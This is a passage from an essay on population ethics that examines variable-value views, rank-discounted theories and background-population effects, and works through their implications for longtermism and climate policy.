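The ranking reverses because the Egyptians come between the two hermits in the list, so the worse-off hermit drops from second place to twelfth and counts for much less. Three Egyptians would have been enough. But if the Egyptians had lived at a welfare level of 25 or 5, they would have made no difference, because both hermits would have come after them or before them. So what we should do for the hermits depends on whether some long-dead people were better off than one hermit and worse off than the other.

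I find it hard to see why someone moved by Hudson's original case would not be equally troubled by this one.

The original case is also rather special, since the only alternative to creating the hermit is doing nothing. When people decide about having children or population policy, they usually choose between several possible groups of people at different welfare levels, as in the two-hermit case. Pivato regards this dependence on unaffected people as a major problem for the whole family of theories.

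Sider says he does not advocate geometrism. He used it to show that Hudson's general claim was false, and he ends with the hope that Theory X may be "just around the bend". Spears and Stefánsson know of nobody who defends geometrism, or any other variable-value view that violates Non-Anti-Egalitarianism, as the true theory.

### Two theorems about large populations

Thirty years later, Bossert and colleagues proved two theorems showing that Hudson was nearly right. They cover every theory that ranks perfectly equal populations by *f*(*n*) × (welfare level − reference level), where *f* is positive and never decreases. Hurka's view, Theory X′ and geometrism all have a reference level of zero. The theorems' only assumption about how such a theory ranks unequal populations is the limit property.

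Suppose we start with the ten people in A and keep adding people at 2. The property requires that, once there are enough newcomers, the mixed population is no better than one of the same size with everyone at 2.1, and no worse than one with everyone at 1.9. The same must hold for any starting group, any level for the newcomers and any margin, however small. Theory X′ has the property because the average gets closer and closer to 2. A theory that used the median instead of the average would have it too, since the newcomers eventually become the majority.

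One theorem states that any such theory with the limit property violates the Mere Addition Principle if it avoids the repugnant conclusion. If a theory avoids the repugnant conclusion, some population A of excellent lives is better than any larger population at some low level, say 2. By the limit property, adding enough people at level 1 to A produces a mixed population that is no better than one with everyone at level 2. The mixed population is therefore worse than A, even though the added people have lives worth living.

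The other theorem, mentioned earlier, concerns the sadistic conclusion. To see why it holds, suppose *f* has a ceiling, and start with so many people at 100 that further numbers hardly matter. If we add one person in misery, the result is about as good as if everyone were just below 100. If we instead add a vast number of people at 50, the result is about as good as if everyone were just above 50. The extra people add too little value to make up the difference, so it is better to add the person in misery. A theory can also avoid the repugnant conclusion by having a reference level above zero, and a similar argument then works with good lives below that level.

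Geometrism falls outside both theorems because the best-off person counts in full, however many others there are. If one person at 100 is joined by more and more people at 10, the population's value approaches 100 + 90 = 190, which is also the limit for a population with everyone at 19. The limit property requires that enough people at 10 bring the mixed population down to the value of one with everyone at 11, but no number of them does.

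Hudson's claim therefore holds for any compromise that resembles the average view in all large populations, including unequal ones. Sider's counterexample works because geometrism resembles the average view only in large populations where everyone is equally well off, which is also why it gives almost no weight to people far down the list.

### Ranking from the worst-off up

An obvious response is to reverse the list. In *Escaping the repugnant conclusion*, the economists Asheim and Zuber (2014) rank everyone in a single list, starting with the worst-off, so that the worst life has the greatest weight. Their general theory also allows a critical level and a transformation of welfare, but the simplest version adds up discounted welfare levels, as Sider does. The table compares this version with the other two theories, using a factor of 0.9 throughout.

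| Population | Theory X′ | Geometrism | Worst-off first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 651 | 651 | 651 |
| A+ | 19.9 | 655 | 10 |
| Z | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Two people at 10 | 19 | 19 | 19 |
| Two people at 19 and 0.5 | 18.5 | 19.45 | 17.6 |

Ranking from the worst-off up favours the equal pair and makes Z better than A+. It avoids the repugnant conclusion because the total value of lives at a given level still has a ceiling, however many there are. But like Theory X′, it rejects the mere addition step in Ng's proof, and it does so more severely. A badly-off newcomer takes first place in the ranking and moves everyone else down one, which lowers their weights. Adding an eleventh person to A makes it worse unless that person's welfare is about 65 or above, compared with about 44 on Theory X′.

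The sadistic conclusion follows as well. Start with one person at 100. If we add someone at −1, the value is −1 + 90 = 89. If we instead add two people at 1, the value is 1 + 0.9 + 81 = 82.9, because the original person drops two places instead of one. On this theory, adding the unhappy person is therefore better. Bossert and colleagues show that this holds for every version of the theory, including those with a positive critical level. Their 2021 draft treated the result as a case of their theorem, but the published version corrects this. The theory lacks the limit property, since the worst-off person always counts in full, so the result needs a separate argument.

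Asheim and Zuber's theory avoids what Arrhenius calls the very sadistic conclusion, that for any population of terrible lives, some population of lives worth living is worse. It also never implies that adding a bad life is an improvement. But Hudson's worry remains. In a later paper, *Rank-discounting as a resolution to a dilemma in population ethics* (2018), Asheim and Zuber accept that on views like theirs we have to consider the existence and welfare of unaffected people when evaluating a population policy.

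A theory can favour equality and avoid both the repugnant and the sadistic conclusion, but Bossert and colleagues' example is extreme. Their theory ranks populations of two or more people solely by the welfare of the worst-off person, so Adam and Eve, at 100 each, would again make the world worse by having a hundred children at 99.

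## What diminishing value implies for the long-term future

Variable-value views discount additional lives most heavily in large populations, so they should differ most from the total view over the long-term future, where the numbers are largest. In *How to neglect the long term*, Wilkinson (2023) describes *longtermism* as the view that, in at least some of the most important decisions we face today, the best option is the one that is best for the long-term future. Much of the case for longtermism rests on how many people may live in the future. About eight billion people are alive now, and Wilkinson thinks our descendants may well outnumber us by more than 100,000 to one.

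The argument from scale is that if every good life adds its full welfare to the value of the world, then even a tiny increase in the chance that humanity survives can be worth more than a large benefit to everyone now alive. Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, estimate that about 10¹⁷ people will live if the population stays at today's level until the Earth becomes uninhabitable. They also cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate that a civilization that settled space and ran minds on computers could support 10⁵² lives of a hundred years each.

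A ceiling on the total value that additional good lives can add seems to block this argument, because having a million times as many of them would then not make up for a chance of success a million times smaller.

### Ten trillion successors

Suppose a hundred billion people have lived so far, including those now alive, with an average welfare of 10. We can either raise the welfare of each of the eight billion people now alive by 1, or ensure that ten trillion more people live in the future, with a welfare of 20. On the total view, the first option adds eight billion units of welfare and the second adds 200 trillion, so the second is worth 25,000 times as much.

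Theory X′ multiplies average welfare by a dampening function. Suppose a hundred billion people are enough to bring that function close to its ceiling. Then only the average matters. The present gain raises it from 10 to 10.08, and the successors raise it from 10 to about 19.9, about 124 times as much. The average can never reach 20, so no number of people at level 20 is worth more than 125 times the present gain.

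If we rank gambles by expected value, we can use these ratios to find the smallest chance of success worth taking. On the total view, we should give up the present gain for any chance above 1 in 25,000 of securing the successors. On Theory X′, the chance has to be above 1 in 124, or about 0.8 per cent. A project with a one in a thousand chance of saving humanity is therefore worth it only on the total view.

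The successors' welfare also matters through its effect on the average. If their welfare is 10, they leave the average unchanged and add no value. If it is 9, they lower the average to about 9.01, a loss 12 times as large as the present gain. On this version of Theory X′, it would be better for humanity to die out than to have ten trillion successors whose lives are nearly as good as the average so far.

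All this depends on where the ceiling is. If we choose the fraction in the dampening function so that the ceiling is ten trillion, a population of a hundred billion is still on the steep part of the curve, and the successors are worth about 15,800 times the present gain. Much of the argument also holds under Hurka's own method of adding up value over time, because it puts no limit on the value of duration. Near the ceiling, raising everyone's welfare by a tenth for eighty years is worth as much as eight more years at the old level, and a further million years at that level would be worth 125,000 times as much.

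A ceiling also does not weaken our reasons to improve lives that people will live anyway. If the ten trillion successors are certain to exist, raising each of them by 1 is worth 1,250 times as much as raising each of the eight billion by 1, on both Theory X′ and the total view. Wilkinson notes that some critics, such as the philosopher Kieran Setiya, take longtermists to assume that an extra good life always makes the world better. The case for improving the future does not need that assumption, though the case for ensuring that there is a future depends more on it.

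### Adding everyone else

The worked case counts only human beings. But Theory X′ depends on the average welfare of everyone who ever exists, possibly including animals and beings on other planets. Most of them belong to the background population, whose existence and welfare our choice does not affect.

Tarsney and Thomas prove that, given a large enough background population, many non-additive views rank options the same way as some additive view. The researcher Carl Shulman had sketched this idea in a 2014 blog post. On an additive view, each life contributes an amount that doesn't depend on any other life, and the value of the world is the sum of these amounts. The total view is additive, and so is a critical-level view, which subtracts a fixed critical level from each person's welfare before adding the results.

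The average view is the easiest case. If *N* beings have an average welfare of *c* and we add *n* more at level *u*, the average changes by

*n*(*u* − *c*) / (*N* + *n*).

The top line is the newcomers' total welfare above *c*. In the worked case it is 100 trillion, or 12,500 times the present gain of eight billion. But the successors outnumber everyone before them by a hundred to one, so their contribution is spread over 101 times as many people, which reduces the multiple from 12,500 to about 124. If *N* is vastly larger than *n*, adding the newcomers hardly changes the bottom line. We can then compare options by the top line alone, as we would under a critical-level view with a critical level of *c*.

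On Theory X′ the newcomers also raise the dampening function *f*, but this effect fades faster than their effect on average welfare. Each added person raises *f* by less than the one before, so everyone after the *N*th raises it by less than the average increase per person between *N*/2 and *N*. Because *f* approaches a ceiling, its total rise between *N*/2 and *N* tends to zero as *N* grows. The rise from adding *n* people therefore tends to zero even when multiplied by *N*, while the change in average welfare shrinks only in proportion to 1/*N*. If the background population is large enough, whether the addition is better or worse depends on whether it raises or lowers average welfare.

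The figures below are for the same worked case, but with a background population of 10²⁰ beings at an average welfare of 10. They show the value of the ten trillion successors as a multiple of the present gain.

| Successors' welfare | Total view | Theory X′, humans only | Theory X′, with background |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 25,000 | 124 | 12,500 |
| 10 | 12,500 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | 11,250 | −12 | −1,250 |

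With the background included, a 1 in 12,500 chance of securing the successors at 20 is worth taking. The stakes are about a hundred times higher in both directions, so successors at 9 are also about a hundred times worse than they were without the background.

The theorem also covers Hurka's preferred V2. Several views that subtract a penalty for inequality similarly converge with views that give extra weight to the welfare of the worse-off. Tarsney and Thomas can say how large the background must be for the average view, but no single threshold works for all variable-value views, because *f* could stay almost straight up to any population size. The lack of a threshold doesn't help block the argument from scale, since where *f* is almost straight, Theory X′ is almost the total view. The ceiling blocks the argument only if *f* has already flattened and the future is large compared with the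 background.

### How large is the background?

About 10¹¹ humans have ever lived. Tarsney and Thomas assume that at least 10¹¹ mammals have been alive at any time since the dinosaurs died out 66 million years ago, and that a tenth of them die each year, which gives about 6.6 × 10¹⁷ mammals over that period. A similar calculation for all vertebrates over 500 million years gives 5 × 10²⁰. These are low estimates, but even the larger one is far smaller than Bostrom's 10⁵².

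Life elsewhere could make the background population larger than any future population we could have. The universe appears to be at least a hundred times as large as the part we could ever reach, so if life arises independently in many places, at least 99 per cent of it should be beyond our influence. This estimate is much more speculative than the one for mammals, as Tarsney and Thomas admit.

They then apply these figures to extinction on the average view. Ten billion people now have an average welfare of 1, and there is an even chance that 10¹⁷ people at 2 will follow them. The background average is 0. With no background population, giving up 2 per cent of present welfare is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by one percentage point. With a background of 10¹³, a reduction of 1 in 200,000 is enough. With a background of 10²⁰, one in a billion is enough, almost exactly as on the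 matching critical-level view. When the background is 10¹³, the importance of survival depends on the size of the background and hardly at all on the size of the future population.

The figure of 10¹³ includes past mammals in proportion to their lifespans and number of cortical neurons, which addresses the objection that a mouse should count for less than a person. Someone who gives animals no weight would count only past humans and whatever exists elsewhere.

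Another is to apply our theory only to our causal future, ignoring everything we cannot affect. This would also deal with Hudson's ancient Egyptians. But it gives up the idea that we have reason to make the world as a whole better, and it can lead people with the same values to work against each other. Suppose Ann and Bob each maximize the average in their own future. Ann can create either one person at 0, who will be dead before Bob chooses, or one person at −1, who will live later. Bob can then create either three people at 5 or one at 6. If Ann creates the person at 0, Bob will create the one at 6, and Ann's average will be 3. If she creates the person at −1, Bob will create the three at 5, because averaging in the bad life now makes that the better option for him, and Ann's average will be 3.5. So Ann creates the person at −1, although both would prefer the person at 0 followed by the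 three at 5.

The more serious difficulty is that nobody knows the average welfare of the background. If it consists mostly of small animals that die young, the average is probably close to zero and may be negative. Suppose it is −5. Ten trillion successors at −1, whose lives are not worth living, would then be worth 5,000 times the present gain. Mogensen (2023) notes in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that someone sympathetic to such views could judge human survival desirable even if future lives are on average not worth living. Hurka's later repair prevents this by measuring value by total welfare whenever the average is below zero. But with a negative background, the repaired view agrees with the total view, so the argument from scale applies in full again.

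If the background consists mostly of alien civilizations at welfare level 25, then adding successors at level 20 makes the outcome worse, and preventing their existence is worth 6,250 times the present gain. Whether human survival is good or bad would then depend on whether distant aliens are happier than our descendants will be. On the total view it doesn't depend on this, though we still have to guess how well our descendants' lives will go.

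Tarsney and Thomas add that such views are open to manipulation. If we maximized average welfare and the inhabitants of the Andromeda galaxy maximized total welfare, they could create vast numbers of beings with zero welfare and send us proof. We would then have to act as if we held the total view. Tarsney and Thomas do not consider this a strong objection, since nearly everyone is open to some kind of exploitation.

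### Views that weight people by rank

Rank-weighted views order lives by welfare and weight each life by its rank, so the weight of an added life depends on the background population. Tarsney and Thomas examine Asheim and Zuber's theory, which ranks lives from worst-off to best-off and gives each life less weight than the one before it. If each weight is 0.9 times the previous one and the background is 86 people at welfare 100, it is better to add two people at 99 than one at 98 and one at 1,000, because the person at 1,000 ranks last and counts for almost nothing. As the background grows, worse-off newcomers gain absolute priority over better-off ones. In some cases, adding one superb life just below the best in the background is so bad that no number of even better lives can compensate. Tarsney and Thomas call this the Snobbish Conclusion and think it crazy.

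Sider's geometrism counts the best-off first, so the priority is reversed. With a hundred background people at 10, adding one person at 11 raises the value by about 1, while adding any number of people at 9 raises it by at most 0.0024. In the worked case, if everyone so far is at 10, the ten trillion successors at 20 raise the value from 100 to 200, and fifty successors would raise it almost as much. The present gain raises it from 100 to 110, so the successors add only ten times as much as the present gain, and a background at 10 does not change that ratio.

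Geometrism therefore resists the argument from scale much better than Theory X′ does. But if the background also contained a thousand aliens at 15, they would rank between the successors and the people now alive, and raising eight billion people from 10 to 11 would be worth almost nothing.

### Repugnant choices among additions

Spears and Budolfson (2021), in *Repugnant conclusions*, use background populations to challenge the claim that variable-value views avoid the repugnant conclusion. Suppose ten people with welfare −10 exist whatever we do, and we can add either ten people at 9 or 10,000 people at one millionth. Adding the excellent lives brings the average to −0.5, while adding the barely good ones brings it to about −0.01. The average view therefore favours the barely good lives, and so does Theory X′. The total view favours the excellent lives, because they add 90 units of welfare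 rather than 0.01.

Hurka's repaired view agrees with the total view here, but we can use A and Z to build a similar case in which every life is worth living. Suppose a million people at 1 exist whatever we do. Adding the ten people in A, at 100, raises the average by 0.000990. Adding the thousand people in Z, at 2, raises it by 0.000999. Since *f* is at its ceiling, it is better to add Z. Theory X′ and the repaired view rank A far above Z when nobody else exists, but they rank adding Z above adding A when there is already a large population with low welfare.

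Spears and Budolfson prove that this happens on a very wide range of views. Their main assumption is essentially the limit property from Bossert and colleagues' theorems. Geometrism lacks this property but has a similar consequence. If the background contains enough lives better than the best newcomer's and enough worse than the worst newcomer's, no newcomer counts for much. Creating many terrible lives can then be better than creating many wonderful ones, if it also gives the best-off person a tiny benefit. Spears and Budolfson conclude that, since every plausible theory has some such implication, avoiding the repugnant conclusion should not be a condition on theories of population.

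This assumes that an unaffected population makes no difference to how repugnant a choice is. A value holist like Chappell can deny that. Someone who prefers A to Z because everyone in A flourishes need not care as much which group we add to a million drab lives, since the resulting world is drab either way. But every real choice has an unaffected population, if only the people who have already died. If holism rules out the repugnant conclusion only when nobody else ever exists, it doesn't rule it out in any decision we will actually face.

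### What follows for policy

The United Nations' climate panel has said that climate policy depends greatly on whether society should promote total or average wellbeing. Arrhenius, Budolfson and Spears (2021) dispute this in *Does Climate Change Policy Depend Importantly on Population Ethics?*. In *Does the Repugnant Conclusion Have Important Implications for Axiology*, Budolfson and Spears (2022) argue that harm to average welfare is already enough to justify cutting emissions as fast as is politically feasible, so someone who also cares about the number of future people has no faster option to choose. The total and average views may differ on how bad delay would be, but they imply the same policy.

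They may also agree more than we would expect about population growth. If future people will be better off than past people, adding more of them raises the average over all time, even if this makes each of them slightly worse off. The average view can therefore favour a larger future population than we now expect.

For harder cases, Budolfson and Spears suggest testing a policy against a family of theories that multiply average welfare, less any critical level, by population size *n* raised to a power between 0 and 1. A power of 0 gives the average view and a power of 1 gives the total view. For powers in between, the multiplier has no ceiling as the population grows, so the family excludes the views Hurka and Ng had in mind. However, Tarsney and Thomas prove that if one outcome is better than another on both the average and total views, it is better on every view of the same form as Theory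 X′. So if a policy's outcome is certain, checking the average and total views is enough.

Two views can agree about which outcome is better but disagree about how much to risk or give up for it. In the worked case, the total view and Theory X′ both favour the successors over the present gain, but the smallest chance worth taking differs between them by a factor of about 200. Budolfson and Spears say that uncertainty about population ethics is not an important problem for policy, but this is much more convincing for emissions than for spending on preventing extinction.

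Even on the total view, we would have to compare preventing extinction with other ways of influencing the future. Alexandrie and Eden (2025) argue in *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?* that mitigating extinction risk is not uniquely cost-effective "in standard population models".

*No easy eutopia*, a 2025 essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, measures the value of a future by the risk of near-term extinction we should accept to get it. We can use this measure to compare a vast future with a large one. Suppose we can either have ten trillion successors at level 20 for certain or gamble on having a million times as many at the same level, with extinction if we lose. On the total view, we should gamble if the chance of winning is above one in a million. On Theory X′ without a background population, the chance has to be above 99 per cent, because the smaller future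 already achieves nearly all the value that numbers can add. With 10²⁰ beings at level 10 in the background, a chance of about one in 900,000 is enough.
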